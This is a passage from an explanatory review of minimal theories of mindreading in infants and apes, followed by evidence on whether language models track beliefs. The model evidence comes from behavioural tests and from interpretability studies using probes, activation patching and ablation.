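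Part of their motivation comes from adults. In some experiments, adults are slower to report where a ball is if an onlooker has a false belief about it, even when the onlooker is irrelevant to the task. In others, thinking about beliefs is slow and takes up attention and memory. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that people have two ways of keeping track of beliefs, of which the quick one does not represent beliefs as such. They build it up from four principles, two of which use registration, the relation that Kano's apes might have been tracking:

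1. **Goals:** bodily movements form units directed at outcomes. The outcome is what the movements are for, and an observer can identify it without thinking of an intention.
2. **Encountering:** an agent can't act on an object he has not encountered. This would be enough for subordinates in the uninformed trials of Hare and colleagues.
3. **Registration as a condition of success:** an agent registers an object where he last encountered it, and succeeds only if it is still there. This covers the misinformed trials.
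4. **Registration as a cause:** an agent acts as if the object were where he registers it. This predicts where a mistaken person will search, and so covers the infants tested by Onishi and Baillargeon.

The principles are not strictly true, but someone who used them would often predict correctly. A registration can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can, but it differs from a belief in being a relation between an agent, an object and a place. An observer who tracks only registration therefore cannot follow mistakes about identity. If Charly and Samantha are the same person, Mitch may still believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is. But if he registers Charly there, he registers Samantha there too, just as anyone standing to the left of Charly is standing to the left of Samantha.

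Butterfill and Apperly propose testing infants with a puppet that looks like a different person from each side. A woman across the table sees "Charly" come out from behind a screen and go back. The puppet turns round where only the infant can see it, and then the woman sees "Samantha" come out and leave. The woman then reaches behind the screen, where nothing is left. This should surprise an infant who tracks only registration, because the woman saw the only puppet leave, but not an infant who understands that she thinks there are two puppets.

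In a reply in the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*, Butterfill mentions an experiment by Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues in which younger children failed to track mistakes about identity. He adds that infants understand identity itself by 14 months, so that was probably not the children's difficulty. Rose Scott and Baillargeon had claimed in 2010 that 18-month-olds can track such mistakes, based on an experiment with two toy penguins, only one of which came apart. Butterfill and Apperly answer that the infants needed only to think about kinds of penguin. The adult in the experiment expected one of each kind, so if the penguin she could see looked solid, she would expect the covered one to be the kind that comes apart.

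Zawidzki, in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, doubts that even the puppet test would work. An infant might take the two faces for two objects stuck together, and think that the woman had not registered that they always move together. The infant would then expect her to reach, without attributing any mistake about identity. Butterfill and Apperly allow observers to attribute registrations of things other than location, such as types of food. The more kinds of registration they allow, the fewer failures their account predicts, so they need to specify before the experiment what a subject can register.

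Zawidzki also argues that the distinction between tracking and representing depends on which theory of content one accepts. On Millikan's theory, an animal that evolved to avoid foul odours because they indicate toxins does represent toxicity, and representing it "as such" involves nothing more. If representing is instead a more robust kind of tracking, the minimal account becomes hard to distinguish from its main competitor, the view that infants have the full concept of belief but lack the attention and memory to use it reliably. Both accounts predict that children will improve gradually.

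It is also uncertain whether someone who represents only registrations is representing minds. Zawidzki objects to Butterfill and Apperly's appeal to Whiten's intervening variables because an observer could think of registration as a relation between a person and a situation. The situation need not be actual, just as a person's goal need not be. Butterfill accepted in the symposium that they had been wrong to treat being an intervening variable as sufficient for being a mental state. Something an animal swallows may come between one piece of behaviour and another without being a mental state. He still thought that registration resembled clear cases of mental states closely enough to be called one.

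Buckner objected that observers could track registration from cues, which he sees as the problem of distal content again. His remedy, as for seeing, is that a subject who represents registrations should be able to pick up some new signs that an agent has registered something. Butterfill and Apperly also cite the dot-counting experiment as evidence against pure behaviour reading, but arrows, to which nobody attributes registrations, had the same effect there.

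### Requiring metarepresentation

On a stricter view, an observer represents a mind only if she represents another's state as a representation that could be wrong. Butterfill and Apperly accept that their minimal theory does not meet this requirement, because encountering and registering are relations to objects. To meet it for seeing, an observer would have to understand that a thing can look different to someone from how it is. Lurz's fake-banana test checks for this understanding, and the puppet tests check for the equivalent understanding of belief.

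The requirement has a good rationale, because a line of gaze can reach the banana or miss it, but it can't reach it incorrectly. An observer who understands that the dominant is wrong about the banana's colour has therefore grasped a feature of seeing that lines of gaze lack. But the requirement is too strict as a condition on all mindreading. Philosophers disagree about whether seeing is a representation at all, as Butterfill and Apperly point out, and someone who thinks it is not can still know that other people see things.

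Buckner adds that illusions play a minor part in how people ordinarily deal with one another. When they do matter, the observer usually sees the illusion too. Lurz suggested that chimpanzees might have evolved to attribute illusory appearances because a subordinate who knows about an insect disguised as a leaf could predict that the dominant will overlook it. But the insect still looks like a leaf to the subordinate, so she could make the prediction from her own inclination to treat it as a leaf.

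Metarepresentation does not solve the problem of distal content either. An object's looking orange to someone has signs, just as his seeing it does. We can replace how the object looks to him with Buckner's equivalence classes as easily as we can replace his seeing it with lines of gaze. Requiring an animal to represent something more sophisticated does not settle what would make its state about that thing.

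### Accounts that reject the contrast

The philosopher Shaun Gallagher thinks the choice between reading behaviour and inferring hidden states is a false one. In a 2012 paper with Povinelli, which ends in a debate between them, he defends an enactive account, on which perceiving what someone is doing already includes a sense of how one could respond. His example is an experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues with 18-month-olds, in which an adult tried to open an empty box that had earlier held a toy. If he had not seen the toy move to another box, the infants tended to lead him to that box. If he had seen it move, they helped him with the box he was trying to open. Gallagher says the infants knew what the adult had been in a position to see, and that this and his present action showed them how to help without their having to infer a belief. *From False Beliefs to True Interactions* extends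 the approach to chimpanzees, which it treats as perceiving what others' actions make possible.

Gallagher and Povinelli agree that people can think about another person's experience but seldom need to. They disagree about the blindfold experiment by Senju and colleagues. Gallagher says that an infant who has worn an opaque blindfold learns that it works like a wall, and can then perceive that it blocks someone else's view. Povinelli asks how the infant gets from one case to the other. Wearing a blindfold is like being in darkness, whereas a wall hides only part of the scene. To treat both as cases of not seeing, and to predict from this where a blindfolded adult will search, the infant needs an idea of what they have in common. Gallagher answers that generalising is part of learning and need not involve the adult's experience. By the end, Povinelli says he may have to reconsider what the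 task shows.

Gallagher is probably right that people rarely infer hidden experiences from behaviour. But perceptions also have content, and "she was in a position to see the toy" could be about her eyes and the barriers or about seeing. Saying that the infant perceives this, rather than infers it, doesn't settle which. Povinelli suggests that the enactive account only identifies more abstract features of behaviour for infants to track, and Gallagher agrees that infants track such features.

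Nanay avoids the contrast by proposing that the observer represents an object instead of a mind. He imagines watching from behind a reinforced window as a tiger creeps up on his neighbour. She hasn't noticed it, so he has no thought about tigers to attribute to her, but he sees the tiger as something for her to run away from. Nanay calls this vicarious representation, which means attributing to an object a property that one cannot fully specify without mentioning another agent. In his view, a subordinate chimpanzee represents one piece of food as edible for the dominant chimpanzee and another as inedible for it, without representing what the dominant sees.

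The tiger is dangerous to the neighbour whether or not she notices it. If "edible for the dominant" works the same way, food behind a barrier is as edible for him as food in the open, and the subordinate has no reason to prefer the food behind the barrier. If food is edible for him only when he has seen it, she must keep track of what he has seen, or of the signs that he has seen it. Nanay says she only has to represent his point of view. But in the misinformed trials, the dominant chose from the same place whether or not he had watched the food move. The subordinate would have had to remember his earlier point of view and what was visible from it, which is close to representing registration.

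Vicarious representation could explain why chimpanzees have done better when competing than when begging. If a competitor eats the food, the chimpanzee can't, so she has to consider what the food offers him. To beg successfully, she would have to consider what her gesture offers the experimenter, which Nanay thinks is much harder. But Townrow and Krupenye's bonobos were cooperating when they pointed out food, so at least some apes adjust to what others have seen even when they aren't competing.

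### The demand on each theory

Theories of content differ on what makes a representation about a mental state, and so on what it would take for such a representation to have effects that a representation of behaviour could not. Some set a standard that nothing could meet, and others set one that almost anything would. Buckner's theory is the most useful for research because an animal could either pass or fail its tests.

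| What makes her state about seeing or believing | The unique causal work it must do | Can anything meet the demand? |
|---|---|---|
| It matches the mental state more closely than it matches any sign | Respond to the mental state even when all the signs stay the same | No, and by the same standard nobody thinks about cows |
| Responding to the signs has been useful because of the mental state (Millikan, Papineau) | Bring benefits that depend on what others see or believe | Yes, even a fixed response to lines of gaze |
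| Learning brings it closer to the mental state (Dretske in 1986, Buckner) | Take up new signs of the state and drop old ones that mislead | Possibly; Karg's boxes are some evidence for chimpanzees |
| It plays part of the role of a perception or belief (Butterfill and Apperly) | Predict actions from what agents have encountered, and fail on mistakes about identity | Possibly, if researchers fix in advance what an agent can register |
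| It represents a state that can be wrong (metarepresentation) | Predict actions from how things wrongly appear to someone | Only with a further theory of what makes a state about appearances |

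## What language models' answers to mindreading tests show

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Developers train it on a large amount of writing, adjusting it to assign higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. It answers a question by adding likely words one at a time. Researchers can give it tests written for children because it can complete sentences such as "Maxi will look for his chocolate in the".

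The rival explanation to mindreading is different for language models than for chimpanzees. Povinelli's argument starts from the fact that a chimpanzee observes only behaviour and would have to infer any mental state from it. In a model's training text, human writers have already made that inference. They write that a character thinks the shop is open, and then that she walks there and finds it shut. The text also contains many retellings of false-belief tests, often with the answers. A model could therefore answer correctly about Maxi because similar passages in its training text continued that way.

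Some regularities in text are crude. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally later moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Other regularities could be as general as "people who miss a change act as if it had not happened". A model that applied this rule to any situation, however it was described, would have something much like the behavioural abstractions that Povinelli and Vonk attribute to chimpanzees.

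### Small changes to familiar stories

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski claimed that theory of mind may have emerged spontaneously in language models. According to Hu and colleagues, he gave 11 models two kinds of false-belief task. One follows the story of Maxi's chocolate. In the other, a person finds a closed container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either the models had acquired theory of mind or the tests do not measure it in people.

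Tomer Ullman found that small changes to the tasks could make models fail. In one version, the bag is transparent, so Sam, who finds it, can see the popcorn inside. Models that had passed the original task still answered that she believes it contains chocolate. Natalie Shapira and colleagues found similar failures on a wider set of tasks and attributed the earlier successes to shallow shortcuts.

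A model that continues the familiar story and ignores the altered detail would fail in this way. But Hu and colleagues point out that people also do worse on the altered stories, though not as badly as the models. A model might also get the bag wrong because it makes poor use of the fact that people can see through clear plastic, rather than because it can't represent what Sam believes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many errors on altered tasks have this sort of cause.

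Newer models are harder to trick. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Because Ullman's examples had been public for years and could have been in the training data, the researchers wrote 14 new questions on the same principles. Anthropic's Claude got full marks on ten of them with its reasoning switched on and on four with it switched off.

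With its reasoning on, Claude failed four questions, all involving an object in plain view, and no other model got full marks on any of them. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count this as an error because Adu would see the flower on coming in. They suggest that the models fail because they cannot picture the room. But the right answer is debatable, since Adu might go to the chest before noticing the suitcase. The researchers also compared the models only with one another, not with people.

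Stories in which nobody is mistaken give clearer evidence that models over-apply the familiar false-belief plot. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores from a benchmark of reworded stories about moved objects. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief ones. Longer reasoning raised o1's true-belief score from 37% to 49% but lowered o3-mini's from 65.5% to 28.5%. A high false-belief score means little without the true-belief score, since a program that always named the object's first location would get every false-belief question right.

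These models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may no longer make the same mistakes. That alone would not show that they reason better about minds, because developers may have trained them on the examples the older models got wrong. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". They compare it to a multiplication program that stores the answer to every problem it gets wrong, and so makes fewer errors without ever learning to multiply.

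### Forty-one models and 613 people

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, asked how far the statistics of language can explain people's behaviour on a false-belief task. They tested 41 open-weight models from five families. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, whereas companies can withdraw closed models and seldom disclose their size or training data.

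The 192 passages cover 12 scenarios, with 16 versions of each. In one scenario, David stores wine in the garage and Marta later moves it to the fridge. David is out when she moves it in the false-belief versions and present in the true-belief versions. The final sentence mentions either his belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or only his behaviour ("David looks for the wine in the"). Every passage mentions each place twice, and the versions vary which place comes first and which comes last, so a model can't succeed by repeating the more frequent or more recent word.

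Trott and colleagues did not ask the models to explain anything. They took the probability that each model gave to the two places as the next word and calculated:

`log odds = log Pr("garage") − log Pr("fridge")`

A positive value means the model favours the garage, which is correct if David was out. If he was there, the value should be negative. The human data came from an earlier study in which 613 people each completed one passage.

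| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| Average of the 41 models | 56.4% |
| Best models (versions of OLMo 2 13B) | 74.5% |
| People | 82.7% |

David's presence or absence significantly changed the log odds in 14 of the 41 models, always in the right direction. Neither the amount of training text nor extra training in following instructions had a significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in a model's number of parameters. At that rate, a model ten times the size of the best ones would match people. But seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, scored between 57.8% and 73.4%, so size alone may not close the gap.

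Trott and colleagues then tried to predict people's answers from each model's log odds. If language statistics were enough to explain those answers, adding whether David was present or absent should not have improved the prediction, but it did for every model. This test resembles the demand for unique causal work, because it applies the simpler explanation first and then checks what remains unexplained. But what remains is the effect of David's presence, which the passage itself describes. People who followed Perner and Ruffman's rule, that agents look for things where they last saw them, would show the same effect. The result is therefore evidence that people use something these models have not extracted from text, but not that people use a representation of David's belief.

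The wording of the last sentence gave a different result. People chose the original location more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", and so did most of the models. The size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that writers often use "he thinks that" when the thought is doubtful or false, which a reader could learn from text alone. So people's tendency to attribute false beliefs more often after "thinks" may come largely from how the word is used.

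The study covers only models that gave an immediate next word and excludes the leading closed models. Models that reason before answering might do better. Even a perfect match with people's answers would not show how people read minds, because the models were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The people who wrote that text also understand minds, so its statistics are partly a record of their mindreading.

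### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about language models largely because they mean two things by theory of mind. Suppose that a person observes an action `A` and attributes a mental state `M`, while a model given the same action attributes `M′`:

`M = f(A)` and `M′ = f′(A)`

Claims about language models can concern whether the answers match (`M = M′`) or whether the computations do (`f = f′`). Most favourable claims are based on matching answers, while most unfavourable ones come from altered stories, which researchers use to show that the computations differ. Both kinds of claim can be true. A still stronger claim is that the shared computation is like a theory, in that it models how mental states cause behaviour and infers the causes of behaviour from the behaviour itself.

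The mirror test illustrates the difference. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and if it touches its forehead, this is supposed to show that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises an arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for children.

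Meeting the demand for unique causal work requires showing what an inner state contributes to the computation, and a test score alone cannot show that. Penn and Povinelli's substitution argument applies to a language model too. Whatever the model represents about Sam, it computes from the words in its input, so its answer is also a function of those words.

But Hu and colleagues require more than is needed to meet the demand. A model could work out what Sam believes in a way no human would, then use the result to predict what she does. And if people sometimes rely on rules about behaviour, a model that copied their computation would not be reading minds on those occasions either. To meet the demand, a model needs a state that carries information about Sam's belief and contributes something that its states about the scene or the wording could not. De Haan and colleagues, by contrast, treat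 acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. That is sensible for someone deciding whether to use a model, but it ignores the difference between a mindreader and a good imitation, which researchers might still find by examining a model's internal activations.

### Stating a belief and acting on it

A representation of what someone knows should affect more than the answer to a question about what she knows. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories, and later extended the results to newer models such as GPT-5. In one story, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. There are three questions:

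- **Mental state:** is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- **Behaviour:** will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
- **Judgement:** she paid for the chips; was that reasonable?

The leading models were over 95% accurate on the first question. They were much less accurate on the behaviour question, with a drop of at least 30% even for GPT-5. Only o1-preview did reasonably well on it, with 84.1%. The judgement question was generally even harder.

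The gap is widest in smaller models. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, was right about the mental state 99.4% of the time but about behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model usually predicted that people like Mary would act on facts they could not know. Most three-year-olds make the same kind of mistake about Maxi.

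The 99.4% may also be less impressive than it looks. Gu and colleagues had language models write the stories to a fixed format, in which the main character is always unaware of the key fact. A program that always answered "no" would therefore get full marks on the mental-state question. To rule out the possibility that a model is doing the same, researchers would need matching stories in which Mary has seen the mould.

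On Whiten's proposal, a single state should control many responses, so that they change together. If Llama had such a state for Mary's ignorance, its answers about her awareness, her behaviour and whether she acted reasonably should agree. When Saxena and colleagues added a reminder about the character's mental state to the prompt, accuracy on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model can therefore predict behaviour from a mental state, but often doesn't unless the text states it. Showing the model an answered example instead of the reminder raised accuracy on behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy on judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. If a single state controlled both answers, the correction should have improved both.

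Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict other agents, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's behaviour to them. They had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. Models gained a point for each win and lost a point for each loss. They measured functional theory of mind by regret, which is how many points per round a player falls short of perfect play. Choosing at random gives a regret of about 1.

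| Player | Opponent's moves predicted | Regret if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (smaller version) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 could predict that the opponent would play Rock again and still play as if it had made no prediction. Using separate prompts for predictions and moves does not seem to explain this, because Mixtral played no better when Riemer and colleagues included its own predictions in its prompt. Its regret was 0.64, although 92% of those predictions were correct. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 when they told it the opponent's actual next move, so its difficulty must have been in choosing a reply. Riemer and colleagues blame trouble with reasoning over a long record of play. The DeepSeek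 model, which reasons before it answers, played almost perfectly but predicted badly.

These games test whether predictions guide actions, but not whether the predictions depend on representing anyone's mind. The simple program predicts by counting past moves and learns its own moves from their rewards, and it does well on both measures. Riemer and colleagues accept this, because they define both abilities without requiring representation of mental states. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) describes a test in which the model's goal is to leave characters with particular beliefs. It does this by sending them to different rooms of a simulated environment, so that each witnesses some events and misses others. A model could still plan with a rule about who was in which room, but it couldn't succeed just by giving a stock answer to a question about belief.

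When a model says that Mary does not know about the mould, but this doesn't change what it predicts she will do, something in the model still caused the answer. That could be a representation of Mary's mind, but it could equally be a learned link between this kind of story and the word "no". The reminder gives better evidence, because there the attribution changes what the model predicts Mary will do. But a model that has learned how text usually continues after "Mary does not know about the mould" would respond to the reminder in the same way.

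## Looking for representations of belief inside language models

Researchers cannot set a chimpanzee's inner states directly, but with an open-weight language model they can record every inner state as the model processes a story, overwrite any of those states, and let the computation continue. To test whether a model answers a question about Maxi by representing what Maxi thinks, they can look for the state that would represent this, change only that state, and check whether the answer changes.

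A language model divides a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, each token has a long list of numbers called an activation. Components called attention heads copy information from the activations of earlier tokens to those of later ones. The activation of the last token at the last layer determines which token the model predicts next.

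### Reading a state and changing it

Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. While she is busy, a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version of the story Noor sees the swap, and in the other she doesn't. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, followed each version with a statement about what is in the pitcher:

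| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True for Noor? | True in fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | It contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | It contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | It contains oat milk | Yes | No |

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a given piece of information off a network's activations. To build one for Noor's point of view, researchers take four steps:

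1. They run the model on many stories of this kind, each followed by a statement, and record what one attention head produces at the last token.
2. They label each recording with whether the statement is true for the main character.
3. They fit a list of weights `w` and a constant `b` so that `σ(w·x + b)` is close to 1 when the label is "yes" and close to 0 when it is "no". Here `x` is the recording, and `σ` squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
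4. They test the probe on recordings that they did not use for fitting.

Probing for the last column is easy, because a head only has to encode whether the statement matches what is in the pitcher. The third column is harder, because it also depends on whether Noor saw the swap. If a head only encoded those two facts separately, no weighted sum of them could get more than three of the four rows right. So if a probe does better than that, the model has already combined the two facts in that head.

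But a successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), for example, a probe could easily read from a model's activations how settled it was on an action. Yet pushing those activations towards a particular action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push did. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) therefore requires that a state inside a model be used by the model, as well as accurate, to count as a belief.

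Researchers can test for use by activation patching, a causal intervention that *PatchLens* (2026) explains in terms of three runs. Applied to Noor, it works like this:

1. In the source run, the model gets the version in which Noor sees the swap. Asked what she believes is in the pitcher, it answers "almond milk".
2. In the target run, it gets the version in which she doesn't, and answers "oat milk".
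3. In the patched run, it gets the second version again, but the researchers replace one activation with the corresponding activation from the source run.

If the answer is now "almond milk", the copied activation was enough to change it. Noor still misses the swap in the text, so the change cannot have come from there. If the answer is still "oat milk", the model must also carry the relevant information somewhere else. Researchers repeat the patch at different layers and tokens to find out where it works. They can also set a component's output to zero, which is called ablation, to see what the model can no longer do.

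Zhu and colleagues probed the attention heads of Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was actually true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether it was true from the character's point of view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. The researchers then shifted the activations of the heads with the best probes in various directions while the model answered questions about the character's belief. They did the same with a DeepSeek model of similar size.

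| Model and direction of the push | True-belief stories | False-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no push | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, "true for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, "true for the character but false in fact" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no push | 73% | 47% | 37% |
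| DeepSeek, "true for the character but false in fact" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Pushing along the direction for the character's belief had no effect, even though the probe could read that direction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal about the facts overpowered it. Pushing along the joint direction worked, and nearly doubled the share of stories that Mistral got right in both versions. That share barely changed for DeepSeek, because it lost about as much on some stories as it gained on others. Pushing the model towards whichever answer doesn't match the facts would have the same effect, so the DeepSeek result is poor evidence that the researchers had found the model's representation of somebody's belief.

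### Looking the answer up

Pushing a model's activations in a direction can show that the direction matters, but not how the model gets from the story to the answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked out how this happens for very simple stories, mainly in Llama 3 70B. In one such story, Bob fills an opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes her container holds.

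A language model processes the story before it reaches the question, so it can't know which detail it will need. According to Prakash and colleagues, it handles this much as a cloakroom does, where one half of a ticket stays on the coat and the owner keeps the other half:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or the second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for "second character" and "second container" together with the mark for "second drink".
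3. When the question mentions Carla and her container, the model brings copies of their marks to the end of the question.
4. An attention head matches these copies with the marks stored at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
5. The model uses that mark to look back again, and this time it fetches the word "coffee".

To test this account, the researchers wrote a donor story with the order reversed and new drinks, so that Carla comes first and has tea. They copied the activation at the end of the question from the donor story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the model had already retrieved the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which Carla has in neither story. The copied activation must have represented something like "the first drink", which is tea in the donor story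 and beer in the original.

This is much stronger evidence than a patch that only carries over the donor's answer, because Prakash and colleagues had written down the whole procedure in advance, and it predicted an answer that nobody would otherwise expect. They also found another lookback in stories that say whether one character can observe the other. If Carla cannot observe Bob, the model answers "unknown", as instructed, when asked what she believes his container holds. When the researchers replaced the activations of the sentence about who can observe whom with those from a story in which Carla can observe Bob, the model named the drink in Bob's container.

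However, no character in these stories has a false belief. Each character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, so the model needs at most what Phillips and Norby require for attributing knowledge and ignorance. When Carla fills her own container, her belief about its contents matches what it holds. Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism in the longer stories from which Zhu and colleagues took the example of Noor, and some of those stories involve false beliefs. But to find out how a model keeps a belief apart from the facts, researchers need stories in which the two conflict and the model has to report both.

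### Separating belief from fact

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used such stories. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, along with models from other families, and carried out their main interventions on models with 7 and 14 billion. Smaller models were unreliable or tended to repeat the last colour mentioned. The stories came in three forms:

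- **Asserted belief:** "Anna believes the cup is blue. Anna thinks the cup is …"
- **Derived belief:** Anna paints the cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is …"
- **Belief against reality:** "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model has to complete either "Anna thinks the cup is …" or "In fact the cup is …"

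The researchers searched the model's activations for a small slice of about eight dimensions that determines the colour in the answer. When they copied this slice, which they call a value slot, from a story with a red cup into one with a blue cup, the model answered "red".

The models store asserted and derived beliefs in largely the same slot. In the base models, which had no training to follow instructions, a slice found with one kind of belief kept between 74% and 97% of its effect when used on the other. The two kinds differ in how the colour gets into the slot. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed its answer about a derived belief in 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about who saw what never changed its answer about an asserted belief.

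Steele and colleagues then tested whether the slot contains Anna's belief or just a colour. They took a slice found using questions about belief and applied it to questions about reality. It kept between 87% and 95% of its effect in the main models, so the slot holds a colour, whether it is the real colour or the one Anna believes. A separate mechanism at the end of the question, which they call a router, selects which colour the model reports. To find it, they took a slice from a different context, such as one saying that somebody believes a box is green, and inserted it at the end of "The cup is …", which the model normally completes with the real colour. The model then gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be in every case, and never "green". The slice therefore made the model report the belief but did not determine which colour it reported.

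A second router does the same for reality, and neither can substitute well for the other. The researchers also removed the routers while leaving everything else unchanged. In OLMo 2 7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about belief from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random slice of the same size had almost no effect. These removal tests matter because searching so many possible slices might turn up one that changes the answer when altered but that the model does not normally use.

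A probe at the colour word distinguished with perfect accuracy between colours from the clause about Anna's belief and colours from the clause about reality, but the slot that controls the answer does not use this information. A researcher who had only the probe might be misled into concluding that the model separates belief from fact there.

The study has some weaknesses. Inserting the belief router into a question that is already about belief should change nothing, but it disrupted some answers in the Qwen models, so the inserted slice carries something besides the instruction to report a belief. The stories also follow a few fixed templates. Steele and colleagues say they did not test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs, since every answer was a colour or, in one check, a material.

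In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a further attempt to separate the two. They built an AI system that forms and tests hypotheses about how language models work, and the system did the research on belief. For instance, it told a model that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, then asked either where James thinks the final is or where it really is (New Jersey). It worked mainly with Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers publish copies of each model saved at different points during training.

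In a Pythia model with one billion parameters, a single attention head mattered most for questions about James's belief, and three others for questions about reality. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%:

| Heads set to zero | Questions about what James thinks | Questions about reality |
|---|---|---|
| The "attributed belief" head | 86% → 34% | 71% afterwards |
| The three "personal belief" heads | 100% afterwards | 78% → 21% |

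Setting randomly chosen heads to zero had little effect, and the model could still predict ordinary text almost as well without its belief heads. Wang and colleagues found a similar arrangement in OLMo. In larger models, the answers about reality depended on more heads (25 in OLMo 7B).

The experiment does not fully justify the names given to these heads. The prompt mentions only one possible answer, Los Angeles, so a model can answer the question about James by repeating it and the question about reality by not repeating it. The name "James" also appears in the statement and the first question, but not in the question about reality. A head that finds an earlier occurrence of the same name and copies what followed would therefore help with the first question only. This is consistent with the training history of the Pythia model, which could answer questions about James early in training but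 took much longer to avoid the false answer. Steele and colleagues avoided the problem by putting both colours in the story and varying their order. Wang and colleagues could have checked for it by replacing James with a leaflet that gives the wrong city. If the same head mattered just as much, it would not be a head for beliefs.

### Hidden states learned from behaviour alone

All these models learned from text in which people describe what others think. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) instead trained small networks on the actions of two simple simulated agents responding to each other. Each agent had a hidden memory that affected what it did next, but the networks, like Povinelli's chimpanzee, had access only to behaviour.

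To predict the next action as well as possible, the network needs to keep track of how probable each hidden state is, given everything so far. It could do this for every combination of the two agents' states, or for each agent separately. Suppose the first agent has three hidden states, and the second has three hidden states and three possible actions. Keeping track of every combination takes 3 × 3 × 3 − 1 = 26 numbers, whereas treating the agents separately takes only (3 − 1) + (3 × 3 − 1) = 10. (The second agent's last action counts as part of its state because the first agent has not yet responded to it.)

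The networks used the less demanding method. Probes recovered the probabilities for each agent almost perfectly, from separate parts of the network's activations. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part for one agent with what it would have been after a different history. The network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for the new probabilities of that agent's hidden state. Replacing the part only partially gave predictions in between. A related paper, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), reports that large language models form states of this general kind when a prompt contains an unfamiliar sequence, and that changing these states changes the models' predictions.

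The study uses "belief" differently, to mean the network's own estimate of an agent's hidden state, and the agents themselves don't believe anything. It adds a case where an observer that learned only from behaviour has a state that is demonstrably about something hidden in another agent, or at least varies very closely with it. It also supports the idea that keeping a separate state for each agent reduces what an observer has to track.

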